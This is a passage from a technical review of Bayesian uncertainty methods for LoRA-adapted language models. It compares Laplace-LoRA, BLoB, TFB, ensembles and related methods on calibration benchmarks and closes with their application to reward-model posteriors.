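The middle term penalises a λ so large that the trained weights would be improbable under the prior. The last term penalises a λ so small that the prior spreads its probability over many adapters that the data then rule out. With θ_MAP and F held fixed, the best value satisfies

λ = γ / ‖θ_MAP‖², with γ = Σᵢ fᵢ / (fᵢ + λ)

where fᵢ are the eigenvalues of F. The quantity γ is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. In the 20-comparison example the solution is λ = 1.04, so the assumed value of 1 was close to what the data would have chosen.

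Yang and colleagues maximise the evidence with 100 gradient steps. As an alternative, they test choosing λ by NLL on validation data, which requires holding out a fifth of the training set. The evidence has an extra weakness for adapters, because the entries of A start at random values that training does not remove without weight decay. These values increase ‖θ_MAP‖² even though fitting the data did not require them, which lowers λ and widens the posterior.

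### Predicting with a linearised model

The most direct way to use the posterior is to draw sets of adapter weights and run the model with each. Laplace-LoRA instead replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ_MAP) + J(x)(θ − θ_MAP)

Here f is the vector of logits, the model's scores for the possible answers before conversion to probabilities. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the adapter weights. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian, so the logits have mean f(x, θ_MAP) and covariance Λ = JΣJᵀ. The method samples logits from this distribution, converts each sample to probabilities and averages the probabilities.

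Drawing extra samples takes almost no computation because the network runs forward only once. But the Jacobian requires one backward pass per logit, which is manageable for a question with four options and would be impractical for a full next-token distribution over 32,000 tokens. A reward gap needs only one backward pass because it is a single number.

Yang and colleagues found that sampling the logits jointly worked better than closed-form approximations that ignore the correlations between them. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If two logits each have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a variance of 0.8. A method that ignores the correlation would calculate a variance of 8, which greatly overstates the uncertainty.

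### Redundant factors and flat directions

Linearising the network generally gives better predictions than running the real network with sampled weights, even though it adds another approximation. This is partly because of the redundancy between A and B described earlier, where the factors BG and G⁻¹A give the same update for any invertible matrix G.

The smallest possible adapter, whose update is the product of two numbers, ba, shows the consequence. Suppose the adapter fits the data only when ba = 1, and training ends at b = a = 1. Raising b by s and lowering a by s gives (1 + s)(1 − s) = 1 − s². For small s the product barely changes, so the data contribute no curvature in this direction and the posterior keeps the full prior variance. The Gaussian therefore extends along a straight line, while the settings that fit the data equally well lie on the curve ba = 1. With λ = 1, a sample two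 standard deviations along that line has s = 1.4 and an update of −1 instead of 1.

The linearised model avoids this error because it computes the change in the product as a·δb + b·δa, which is s − s = 0. In a full adapter, the same cancellation occurs for every change of the form δB = BX, δA = −XA, where X is an r × r matrix. At rank 8 this gives 64 flat directions for each adapted weight matrix, and none of them affects the linearised prediction for any input.

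A shortage of data creates far more flat directions. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, show that moving the weights along these directions, to which the training outputs are insensitive, leaves the linearised predictions on the training examples unchanged. It may still change predictions for new inputs. Using sampled weights in the real network does change its predictions on the training examples, because the network departs from its linear approximation.

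The effect was severe when Roy and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to a 44,000-parameter network trained on handwritten digits. Running the network with sampled weights gave an accuracy of 14.6 per cent and an NLL of 3.81. Linearised prediction with the same prior precision gave 92.6 per cent and 0.31. A higher λ reduces the damage from sampling but also shrinks the predicted uncertainty almost to zero. The networks they tested were small image classifiers. Their argument assumes the full curvature matrix, and they note that block-diagonal versions, such as the one in Laplace-LoRA, break the exact invariance.

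Linearisation does not remove every effect of the redundancy. Training could equally have ended at b = 3 and a = 1/3, which gives the same update. If the data do not constrain the product, its linearised variance is (a² + b²)/λ. This is 2/λ for the balanced factors and 9.1/λ for the unbalanced ones, even though the two adapters behave identically. The thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes this dependence on parameterisation as a general problem that can make Laplace approximations unstable. Weight decay favours balanced factors, but Yang and colleagues trained without it.

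### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on Llama-2-7B, which is now several generations old, so their results are useful for comparing methods but are little evidence of how well calibrated current models are. They trained on six question-answering datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples each: two sizes of Winogrande, two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), OpenBookQA (also science) and BoolQ.

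The baselines were ordinary fine-tuning, Monte Carlo dropout (which averages ten predictions with different connections randomly switched off), an average over the last three training checkpoints, and an ensemble of three separately trained adapters. The table gives results after 5,000 training steps, with λ set by the marginal likelihood. Each cell shows ECE in per cent, then NLL.

| Dataset | Ordinary LoRA | Three-adapter ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
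|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 31.2 / 3.15 | 24.7 / 2.46 | 22.8 / 0.98 | 2.1 / 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.0 / 3.28 | 21.9 / 2.32 | 18.2 / 1.21 | 7.4 / 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 / 1.26 | 9.9 / 0.83 | 11.6 / 0.87 | 5.4 / 0.49 |
| Winogrande, medium | 23.0 / 1.51 | 17.9 / 1.18 | 22.6 / 1.45 | 7.4 / 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 / 0.99 | 13.3 / 0.87 | 15.8 / 0.97 | 6.4 / 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 / 0.35 | 3.5 / 0.34 | 4.0 / 0.35 | 2.1 / 0.34 |

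The all-layer posterior greatly improved both ECE and NLL on five of the six datasets. On BoolQ the checkpoint average did slightly better, with an ECE of 1.2 per cent and an NLL of 0.33. Laplace-LoRA made the model less confident in its answers but hardly changed its accuracy, whereas the adapter ensemble raised accuracy by up to 1.9 percentage points.

The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the ordinary adapters had trained for too long. With four examples per step, 5,000 steps amount to about 31 passes through the 640 examples in the small Winogrande set but only two through BoolQ. An NLL of 3.15 on a two-option task is far worse than the 0.69 obtained by giving both options equal probability, and a developer with validation data would have noticed. The posterior lowers the NLL to 0.60, which is much better than 3.15 but only modestly better than guessing.

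A second set of runs held out a fifth of the training data to choose the checkpoint and λ. The held-out data also allowed a comparison with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number. The all-layer posterior had the lower NLL on every dataset, but by only 0.01 to 0.05. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling had the better ECE, 4.6 against 7.5 per cent. When validation data are available, temperature scaling therefore provides most of the improvement.

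The last-layer posterior also did well in these runs, and Yang and colleagues investigated why. With λ set by the marginal likelihood, almost all the variance in the all-layer posterior's logits came from the earlier layers, so the last-layer version was too confident. Tuning on validation data compensated for this by greatly widening the distribution over the last layer's weights, which improves the probabilities but attributes the uncertainty to the wrong layer. Results showed no consistent trend across posteriors covering 8, 16, 24 or all layers, although covering more than eight usually lowered NLL.

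The tests on shifted data used the OpenBookQA adapter. With λ set from the training data, the all-layer posterior reduced ECE on every shifted set, for example from 22.2 to 8.8 per cent on ARC-Challenge and from 35.2 to 24.7 per cent on law questions. But the posterior was still far too confident on the more distant subjects. Its NLL was 1.58 on engineering, 1.74 on law and 1.50 on health, all worse than the 1.39 from assigning equal probability to four options. In the runs with validation data, it roughly matched temperature scaling on these subjects, with an NLL of 1.27 against 1.32 on engineering and 1.68 against 1.65 on law.

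Results on other models were less uniform. With Mistral-7B, the all-layer posterior matched or beat every other method on NLL, but it raised ECE from 16.1 to 21.8 per cent on ARC-Challenge and from 8.5 to 21.6 per cent on ARC-Easy. Accuracy on ARC-Easy was 89.4 per cent, so overconfidence can account for at most 10.6 of the 21.6 points. The rest must be underconfidence, so the posterior was too wide. With RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, and λ set from the training data, Laplace-LoRA did not beat the better of dropout and checkpoint averaging on NLL in any of six text-classification tasks. In the runs with validation data, its NLL was lower than both on four of the six.

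Yang and colleagues expect the running-time overhead given earlier to be about 1 per cent for a single curvature computation. That figure covers only training and accumulating the Kronecker factors, not the backward passes needed for each prediction.

### How the fit can fail

The Laplace approximation assumes that training has reached the maximum of the posterior. Suppose that the preferred response in the earlier example had won all 20 comparisons. With λ = 1, the MAP weight would be 2.1. Training without weight decay has no maximum to reach, because a larger weight always fits the data slightly better. If training stopped at w = 7, the model would predict each preference with probability 0.999, and F would be only 0.018. The Gaussian would then have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.99, so the MAP weight would be almost five standard deviations from the mean.

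The same thing can happen to an overtrained adapter. As its predictions on the training data approach certainty, F shrinks, and the width of the posterior comes to depend mainly on λ. Such a posterior has essentially one adjustable number, as temperature scaling does, which may explain why temperature scaling performed almost as well in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

A poor solution also distorts the choice of λ. In *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) found that the marginal likelihood becomes unreliable when the trained weights are not at a minimum of the regularised loss, as is usual with stochastic training and early stopping. Training for longer did not help. Instead, they keep the Jacobian and curvature from the trained network but find the best weights for the linearised model by solving a convex problem.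 They use those weights in the formula for λ and keep the network's own predictions as the mean. For a 23-million-parameter image classifier with Kronecker-factored curvature, this reduced test NLL from 0.570 to 0.190.

Antorán and colleagues also recommend a separate λ for each group of weights whose scale is arbitrary. They had normalisation layers in mind, but LoRA has a similar ambiguity, since multiplying B by k and dividing A by k leaves BA unchanged. By the same argument, using the marginal likelihood to choose a separate λ for A and for B would make the predicted uncertainty independent of k, though it would still depend on more general choices of G.

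Jiang and Park's experiments show how sensitive the results can be to λ. They work with masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked words over several rounds, and use a posterior to decide which words to fill in first. They leave the adapter untrained, with B = 0, so the posterior is centred on the released model. Changing A alone then has no effect on the output, so A has zero curvature and its entire spread comes from the prior. They also run the real network with sampled weights, which brings back the products of random changes to A and B that linearisation removes.

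They tried values of λ from 100 to 1,000. On a set of programming problems, one configuration reduced ECE from 29.2 to 23.5 per cent with almost no change in accuracy. Another reached 16.3 per cent but lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 56.7 per cent. Weakening the prior further could reduce ECE again, but with a substantial loss of accuracy. Choosing λ by ECE alone would therefore favour a posterior that makes the model less accurate.

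A few hundred examples give a noisy estimate of a 4,096 × 4,096 curvature factor, and the ten directions that Laplace-LoRA keeps may depend on which questions were sampled. Roy and colleagues found that sampled weights fitted better as the training set grew and the number of flat directions fell. However, dataset size alone does not predict whether the method will work. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the largest improvement in ECE on Llama-2-7B came from the smallest dataset, with 640 examples, while the failures on Mistral-7B came from datasets with about 1,100 and 2,250 examples.

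## Other ways to obtain the posterior: variational training, added noise and ensembles

Laplace-LoRA approximates the posterior only near the trained adapter, which is a poor centre for the approximation if it is overtrained. Variational methods fit the distribution during training, so the uncertainty can influence where the centre ends up. Simpler methods add noise to a finished adapter, or train several adapters and compare their predictions. The methods differ in which parameters they make random and in what determines the amount of randomness. Most need several passes through the model for each prediction.

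### Training a mean and a variance together

Variational inference starts with a family of simple distributions q(θ) and searches for the one closest to the posterior. It does this by minimising

(expected loss summed over D, with θ drawn from q) + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term favours distributions whose samples fit the data, and the second penalises distributions far from the prior. Each training step computes a sample as the mean plus the standard deviation times Gaussian noise, so gradients can reach both the mean and the standard deviation.

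Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, applied this to LoRA. Their method, Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, gives each entry of A its own mean M and standard deviation Ω, and trains B as an ordinary matrix. If the prior on each entry of A has variance σₚ², the KL term is, up to a constant,

Σ [ (M² + Ω²) / (2σₚ²) − log Ω ]

For a single weight with curvature f, noise of variance Ω² raises the expected loss by about fΩ²/2. Minimising the expected loss plus the KL term gives Ω² = 1/(f + 1/σₚ²), the same variance as a diagonal Laplace approximation with λ = 1/σₚ². But variational training uses the curvature over the whole region that the samples cover, and it can move the mean M towards places where noise raises the loss less.

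B has no distribution because it starts at zero, and random values in B would make the layer's output fluctuate before the model had learned anything. Random values in A have no effect while B is zero. Giving only A a distribution also halves the number of extra parameters.

This choice determines the covariance of the full weight matrix W = W₀ + BA. Let wⱼ be column j of W and aⱼ column j of A. Then wⱼ equals column j of W₀ plus Baⱼ. The entries of A are independent, so aⱼ has the diagonal covariance Dⱼ = diag(Ω₁ⱼ², …, Ωᵣⱼ²), and

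Cov(wⱼ) = B Dⱼ Bᵀ, with Cov(wⱼ, wₖ) = 0 for j ≠ k

If a vector u is orthogonal to every column of B, the variance of uᵀwⱼ is uᵀB Dⱼ Bᵀu = 0, so all the uncertainty in W lies in the column space of B. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the covariance has rank at most 8 × 4,096 = 32,768, out of 16.8 million dimensions. The layer's output can vary in only eight directions, whatever the input, and BLoB treats those directions as fixed. A small change to the adapter has two parts, δB·A and B·δA, and BLoB includes only the second.

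Wang and colleagues prove that the KL over A equals a KL over W if the prior covariance of each column of W is σₚ²BBᵀ. This prior depends on B, so it changes during training, and because the objective does not penalise the size of B, training can adjust the prior's width freely. Wang and colleagues also reweight the KL term relative to the data-fit term, so the width of the posterior depends on this weight as well as on σₚ.

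Treating the entries as independent can make the model overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example with two weights, the data determine their sum but contain no information about their difference, and each of the N examples contributes a curvature of 1. The true posterior keeps the prior variance of 2/λ for the difference. The variational solution gives each weight a variance of 1/(N + λ), so the difference has a variance of only 2/(N + λ). With 1,000 examples and λ = 1, that is about 0.002 instead of 2. If the reward gap between two new responses depended on the difference, the model would make a confident prediction that the data don't support.

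### Where BLoB's improvement comes from

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the same six tasks as Yang and colleagues, for 5,000 steps with adapters on the queries, values and output layer. BLoB drew one sample per training step, and random sign flips made the noise nearly independent across the examples in a batch. The table gives Wang and colleagues' own results as ECE in per cent, then NLL. "Mean only" predicts with the trained means and no noise.

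| Dataset | Ordinary LoRA | Laplace-LoRA, their rerun | BLoB, mean only | BLoB, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 29.8 / 3.17 | 4.2 / 0.60 | 20.6 / 0.91 | 9.4 / 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.0 / 2.85 | 16.3 / 1.03 | 20.6 / 1.19 | 9.6 / 0.78 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.1 / 1.17 | 33.3 / 0.88 | 9.4 / 0.56 | 3.6 / 0.40 |
| Winogrande, medium | 20.6 / 0.95 | 7.4 / 0.57 | 11.2 / 0.60 | 3.0 / 0.54 |
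| OpenBookQA | 12.6 / 0.73 | 8.7 / 0.52 | 8.4 / 0.56 | 3.8 / 0.50 |
| BoolQ | 3.2 / 0.32 | 1.3 / 0.31 | 2.5 / 0.32 | 1.4 / 0.31 |

On the first five datasets, the mean alone gave 74 to 89 per cent of the reduction in NLL. Training with noise made the adapter less overconfident than the ordinary one, which helped even when the model predicted from a single set of weights. Sampling at prediction time contributed less to the reduction in NLL, but it roughly halved the remaining ECE. It also lowered accuracy somewhat, for example from 70.9 per cent with the mean to 69.1 per cent with ten samples on small Winogrande. Five samples gave somewhat worse NLLs than ten, such as 0.90 against 0.78 on ARC-Challenge.

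The comparison with Laplace-LoRA is less clear. Wang and colleagues reran Laplace-LoRA and got an ECE of 33.3 per cent on ARC-Easy, where Yang and colleagues had reported 5.4 per cent. On ARC-Challenge, the rerun failed to train until Wang and colleagues changed its settings. BLoB's NLLs are between 0.01 and 0.12 lower than those Yang and colleagues obtained with validation data.

BLoB had no advantage on subjects far from its training data. With adapters trained on OpenBookQA, its NLL was 1.38 on college chemistry and 1.46 on college physics, compared with 1.35 and 1.36 for the Laplace rerun. Assigning equal probability to all four options would give 1.39. These results fit the argument about independent weights, although two small test sets cannot establish the cause.

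### Fewer random numbers

BLoB adds about 2.1 million standard deviations to Llama-2-7B. ScalaBL, the method in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), needs only 520 with the same adapters. It inserts a random vector s of length r between the two factors:

W = W₀ + B diag(s) A, with s drawn from a Gaussian with independent entries

ScalaBL trains A, B and the means and standard deviations of s together, with the same kind of objective as BLoB. Samplawski and colleagues' benchmark uses one sample per training step and ten per prediction. If bₖ is column k of B and aₖ is row k of A, a sample changes the layer's output for input x by Σₖ σₖεₖ bₖ(aₖ · x). At rank 8, samples therefore vary along eight directions in the space of weight matrices, compared with 32,768 for BLoB. If x is orthogonal to every row of A, the layer's output for x has no uncertainty. ScalaBL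 can represent uncertainty about how strongly to apply each learned component, but not about the components themselves.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, reduce the fitted uncertainty to a single number for the whole model. Their method, TFB, starts from a finished adapter and works as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition B = U diag(d) Vᵀ, and replace the factors with B′ = U diag(d) and A′ = VᵀA. The product stays the same.
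2. Add independent Gaussian noise to A′, with standard deviation σ/dᵢ in row i.
3. Use binary search to find the largest σ for which the average loss on an "anchor" dataset stays within a chosen tolerance of its original value.

Dividing by dᵢ cancels the scale of B′, so the noise added to each column of W is σUε, with covariance σ²UUᵀ. Like BLoB's noise, it lies in the column space of B, but it has the same variance in every direction in that space. UUᵀ is the same however BA is factorised, so TFB avoids the dependence on parameterisation that affects Laplace-LoRA.

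The anchor data can be the training set and do not need labels, because the original adapter can supply them. Shi and colleagues used 500 training examples, at most five rounds of search and a default tolerance of 0.3 per cent of the original loss.

The tolerance largely determines how uncertain the model will be. For a Gaussian posterior with covariance (F + λI)⁻¹, sampling raises the summed training loss by about γ/2, where γ is the number of directions that the data determine. For an adapter with an average loss of 0.2 on 640 examples, a tolerance of 0.3 per cent permits a total rise of 0.38, which corresponds to γ = 0.77. If the data determined even ten directions, sampling would raise the loss by about 13 times the permitted amount. The default tolerance is therefore better seen as a calibration setting than as a measurement of what the data support.

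Shi and colleagues prove that, if the loss is locally convex in σ, every weight on the KL term has a matching tolerance that gives the same σ. But the prior in their theorem is centred on the trained adapter instead of the frozen model, so it already contains the information in the training data. The proof also doesn't establish that 0.3 per cent is the right tolerance.

Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B to compare ordinary adapters, BLoB's means alone and full BLoB. The table shows the NLLs, with ten samples for each result that involves noise.

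| Dataset | Ordinary LoRA | Ordinary + TFB | BLoB mean | BLoB mean + TFB | Full BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

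Replacing all of BLoB's individual standard deviations with one searched scale changed NLL by at most 0.03. On these tasks, the individual values seem to carry little useful information about which weights are uncertain. The posterior's centre matters more, since BLoB's mean without any noise had a lower NLL than an ordinary adapter with TFB on five of the six datasets.

Limiting the noise to the column space also made little difference. When Shi and colleagues spread the noise over every direction of W, NLL rose from 0.55 to 0.60 on small Winogrande but fell from 1.46 to 1.42 on college physics. Because this noise has the same size in every direction, the test does not show whether a posterior fitted to those extra directions would help.

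TFB saves time mainly when an adapter already exists. On one A100 processor with a batch size of four, TFB's search took 1,452 seconds for BoolQ, compared with 7,251 for training with BLoB. Training the ordinary adapter took another 6,489 seconds, so a developer starting without one would save no time. On small Winogrande, the search was slower than BLoB even without counting adapter training, at 1,203 seconds compared with 371.

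### More flexible distributions

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes the distribution richer. For each of A and B, the method introduces a small "inducing" matrix, 9 × 9 in the main experiments, which controls the larger one. To sample, it draws a small matrix from a Gaussian with independent entries and passes it through a normalising flow, an invertible function with trainable parameters that can turn a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution. Trained projections then expand the result to the size of A or B, and the method adds further Gaussian noise. Because B is random too, samples can leave the column space of the average B. If the small matrices become fixed and the added noise shrinks to zero, the method reduces to a deterministic LoRA update.

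Lin and colleagues report that, on Llama-2-7B with four samples, Bayesian-LoRA had NLLs 0.01 to 0.02 lower than BLoB's on four of the six tasks. But on the two Winogrande sets its NLLs were 0.79 and 0.62, against 0.63 and 0.54 for BLoB. Temperature scaling did better than Bayesian-LoRA on both sets, and 0.79 is worse than the 0.69 that results from giving both options equal probability. Bayesian-LoRA's ECE on small Winogrande was nevertheless only 4.9 per cent.

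The comparison also mixes training conditions. Lin and colleagues put adapters on the queries and keys and used label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct answer and can improve calibration by itself. Their BLoB figures, including the standard deviations, match those of Wang and colleagues, who put adapters on the queries and values.

Bayesian-LoRA's larger reported gains were in mathematical reasoning. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the MATH problem set, NLL over the worked solutions fell from 2.17 to 0.51, compared with 0.81 for a Laplace approximation and 1.21 for BLoB. Accuracy rose from 49.8 to 51.1 per cent. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, NLL fell from 1.10 to 0.72. A test on OpenBookQA suggests that the flow contributes more to accuracy than to calibration. Removing the flow lowered accuracy from 81.6 to 79.0 per cent and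 raised NLL from 0.49 to 0.58, while ECE hardly changed.

Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, let the amount of noise depend on the input. Their method multiplies each entry of A by 1 + √α(x)·ε, where a small additional network computes α from the layer's input x. The layer's output is then

W₀x + BAx + B(√d(x) ⊙ ε), with dᵢ(x) = α(x) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ²xⱼ²

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. At rank 8 the layer needs only eight random numbers for each input vector, because the noise enters after A has compressed the input. The prior variance of each entry is p/(1 − p) times the square of its trained value, so the KL depends only on α and the chosen constant p. The KL formula in the main text has 1 + p where the Gaussian calculation gives 1 − p.

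The posterior p(θ | D) does not depend on the input, so BaLoRA's input-dependent noise does not approximate a single posterior over adapters. This matters for preference data because estimating the uncertainty of a reward gap requires scoring both responses with the same sampled adapter, so that errors common to both cancel. If the noise is drawn independently for each response, these errors do not cancel, and the variance of the gap can be greatly overstated.

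Coscia and colleagues' main language experiment measured only accuracy. Across eight commonsense tasks, they report that BaLoRA had average relative gains over LoRA of about 2.9 per cent on Llama-2-7B and 5 per cent on Llama-3-8B. They say the comparison used identical settings, but the LoRA scores match those they credit elsewhere to another paper. They tested calibration on image classifiers, where BaLoRA's ECE differed from ordinary LoRA's by at most 0.13 percentage points. The best evidence for the uncertainty estimates comes from predicting an electronic property of porous materials. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.346 for BaLoRA and 0.309 for an ensemble of LoRA models.

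Dropout at test time is an older and simpler form of input-dependent noise. The usual implementation deletes each input to A with probability p and divides the remaining inputs by 1 − p. Component i of Ax then has variance p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ²xⱼ², the same as in BaLoRA with α = p/(1 − p), although deleting an input affects all components at once. This formula does not include the number of comparisons, so more data reduces the spread only by changing the trained weights. With p = 0.1 and ten passes, Wang and colleagues found that dropout lowered NLL on small Winogrande only from 3.17 to 2.79. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, NLL fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

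### When an ensemble behaves like posterior samples

A LoRA ensemble consists of several adapters trained separately on one frozen model, usually with different random starting values and data orders. Balabanov and Linander interpret it as a variational posterior made of narrow peaks, one at each trained adapter. Under this interpretation, the variational objective becomes a sum of the members' ordinary losses, each with a penalty on ‖BA‖² from the Gaussian prior.

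This derivation shows how to train each member but does not make the members spread out like the posterior. Only the entropy of the mixture rewards separate peaks in the objective, and separation can raise it by at most log K for K members. For five members that is 1.6 nats, which is small compared with a loss summed over thousands of examples. If the loss had a single minimum, every member would converge to it, however little data there was.

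For a linear model with Gaussian noise, there is a training procedure that does produce exact posterior samples. Let X be the matrix of inputs, y the labels and s² the noise variance. Each member draws its own weights θ₀ from the prior, adds fresh noise e with variance s² to the labels, and minimises

‖y + e − Xθ‖² / (2s²) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

The solution is θ = Σ(Xᵀ(y + e)/s² + λθ₀), with Σ = (XᵀX/s² + λI)⁻¹. Its mean over e and θ₀ is the posterior mean, and its covariance is Σ(XᵀX/s² + λI)Σ = Σ, the posterior covariance. The label noise e produces the correct spread in directions that the data determine, and the prior draws θ₀ produce it in the other directions.

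Members of an ordinary LoRA ensemble share the same labels, and because each one starts with B = 0, they all agree before training, although a posterior based on no data should be widest. Their later disagreement comes from taking different paths through a loss with many minima and from stopping before convergence. This disagreement may still be useful, but it needs testing on held-out data before anyone treats its size as a posterior variance.

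Balabanov and Linander fine-tuned Mistral-7B using ensembles of five rank-8 LoRA adapters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the ensemble overfitted much less than its individual members. On two smaller sets of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, ensembling gave no significant gain, which they attribute to fast overfitting. The members of an ensemble trained on MMLU science and mathematics questions disagreed more about new questions from that set than about CommonsenseQA questions, which they had never trained on, so disagreement was not a reliable sign of unfamiliar data.

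Adapters can also stop disagreeing when they are trained together. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five rank-16 adapters on Qwen3-8B to search for better solutions to four mathematical problems. All five learned from the same generated answers and rewards. Within two to three epochs their A matrices had aligned, and the average mutual information at the most uncertain 7 per cent of tokens was below 0.001.

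Riaz and colleagues prevented this by adding a term that pushes the A matrices towards orthogonal input directions. The term kept mutual information three to four orders of magnitude higher, and their complete method improved the best solution on three of the four problems. However, the strength of the term partly determines how much the adapters disagree, and it would keep them apart even with unlimited data. The method is therefore a way to encourage exploration, and its adapters should not count as posterior samples.

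Published comparisons may also underrate ensembles. Wang and colleagues used only three members and averaged their logits instead of their probabilities, which tends to give more confident predictions when members disagree. Their two main tables also list different NLLs for the ensemble on OpenBookQA, 1.06 in one and 0.75 in the other, apparently because one table swaps the figures for the ensemble and the MAP baseline.

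### Choosing a method

TFB is the easiest of these methods to try on a finished adapter because it needs no gradients. For a new run, BLoB has the better evidence, since its mean improves NLL even without sampling. Shi and colleagues measured BLoB's training time at 1.08 to 1.21 times that of ordinary LoRA. ScalaBL is worth considering if BLoB adds too many parameters and eight directions per layer are enough.

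Prediction can take more computation than the number of samples suggests. Lin and colleagues found that inference took 6.3 times as much computation as with one ordinary adapter for BLoB with four samples, 2.8 times as much for Bayesian-LoRA with four samples, and 4.4 times as much for all-layer Laplace-LoRA. Drawing the samples once and keeping them as fixed adapters avoids generating new noise for every request and ensures that both responses in a comparison are evaluated with the same weights.

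The extra numbers in the table are for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a rank-8 adapter of 65,536 weights, unless the entry gives a different scope. The pass counts come from the experiments above, except that a ten-member ensemble is listed with ten passes.

| Method | Starting point | Extra numbers | Memory while fitting | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | Finished adapter and training data | About 82,000 for the curvature | About the same as ordinary training | 1, plus a backward pass for each logit |
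| TFB | Finished adapter and a few hundred prompts | 1 scale for the whole model | Usually below ordinary training | 10 |
| Test-time dropout | Adapter trained with dropout | None | Same as ordinary training | 10 |
| BLoB | New run | 32,768 variances | Up to 1.11 times ordinary training | 10 |
| ScalaBL | New run | 8 variances and 8 means | About the same as ordinary training | 10 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | New run | 0.42 million for the whole model | 1.003 times ordinary training | 2 to 4 |
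| BaLoRA | New run | A small network to set the noise | 1.2 times ordinary LoRA on an image model | 1 for the mean, several for uncertainty |
| Ten-member ensemble | Ten new runs | 655,360 weights in total | Same as ordinary training if the runs are consecutive | 10 |

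## Putting the posterior on a reward model

Most of the experiments described so far used questions with a fixed set of answers. A posterior over a reward model's adapter gives each reward a mean and a variance, so a developer can penalize responses whose rewards the preference data barely constrain. Interpreting the variance takes some care, because comparisons determine the differences between rewards but not their common level.

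### From comparisons to reward variances

Let g be the gradient of a response's reward with respect to the adapter weights, taken at the trained adapter. For a training pair with gradients g_w and g_l, the reward gap has gradient g_w − g_l. If the model predicts the preference with probability p, the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the curvature

F = Σ p(1 − p)(g_w − g_l)(g_w − g_l)ᵀ, summed over the training pairs

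With the Laplace covariance Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹ and a linearised reward, this gives

r(x, y) ~ N( r_MAP(x, y), gᵀΣg )

The mean is the score from the ordinary trained reward model, so the posterior can change which response best-of-n selects only if the selection rule uses the variance.

The covariance formula for several outputs, which Samplawski and colleagues give for logits, also applies to the rewards of two responses. The variance of their difference is

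Var(r₁ − r₂) = g₁ᵀΣg₁ + g₂ᵀΣg₂ − 2g₁ᵀΣg₂ = (g₁ − g₂)ᵀΣ(g₁ − g₂)

The covariance g₁ᵀΣg₂ tends to be positive for two responses to the same prompt, so leaving it out usually overstates the uncertainty about which response is better.

Kronecker-factored curvature can lose this structure if the code treats the two responses in a pair as separate inputs. Suppose the final layer has two features, with values (1, 1) for the preferred response and (1, −1) for the rejected one, and the model assigns the preference a probability of 0.5. The feature difference is (0, 2), so the pair contributes a curvature of 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Treating the responses separately gives 0.5 for each weight. This makes the posterior for the first weight narrower than the prior, even though that weight has no effect on the comparison. Anyone building a reward posterior should check that the code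 computes curvature from the difference between the two responses.

Scoring also takes more computation than usual. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* criticises Laplace-LoRA for needing backpropagation at test time. With Laplace-LoRA, best-of-n therefore needs a backward pass for every candidate.

### Whether the posterior includes the scalar head

A reward model's head is the linear layer that maps its last hidden features z to a reward wᵀz. Unlike the adapted matrices, the head has no pretrained values and learns only from the preference data. There is good reason to include it in the posterior. If the data never tested a feature and its head weight is close to zero, a posterior that fixes w reflects uncertainty about that feature only if changes to the adapter can move the feature into directions the head already uses.

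Yang and colleagues' 2024 paper describes inference over the LoRA weights but does not say whether the head is included. Code that collects curvature only for layers with LoRA factors will leave the head out. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, froze the language model and fitted a Laplace posterior to the head alone. In Pythia-70M the head has about 512 parameters, few enough to compute the exact Hessian. They used the posterior's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to collect. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, lists the head and the adapter as alternative places for the posterior.

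When the posterior includes both the adapter and the head, a single λ is unlikely to suit them both. If layer normalisation gives each of the 512 features a variance of about 1, then ‖z‖² is about 512. With λ = 1, the head alone would give every reward a prior standard deviation of about 23. Setting λ = 512 for the head would reduce this to about 1.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

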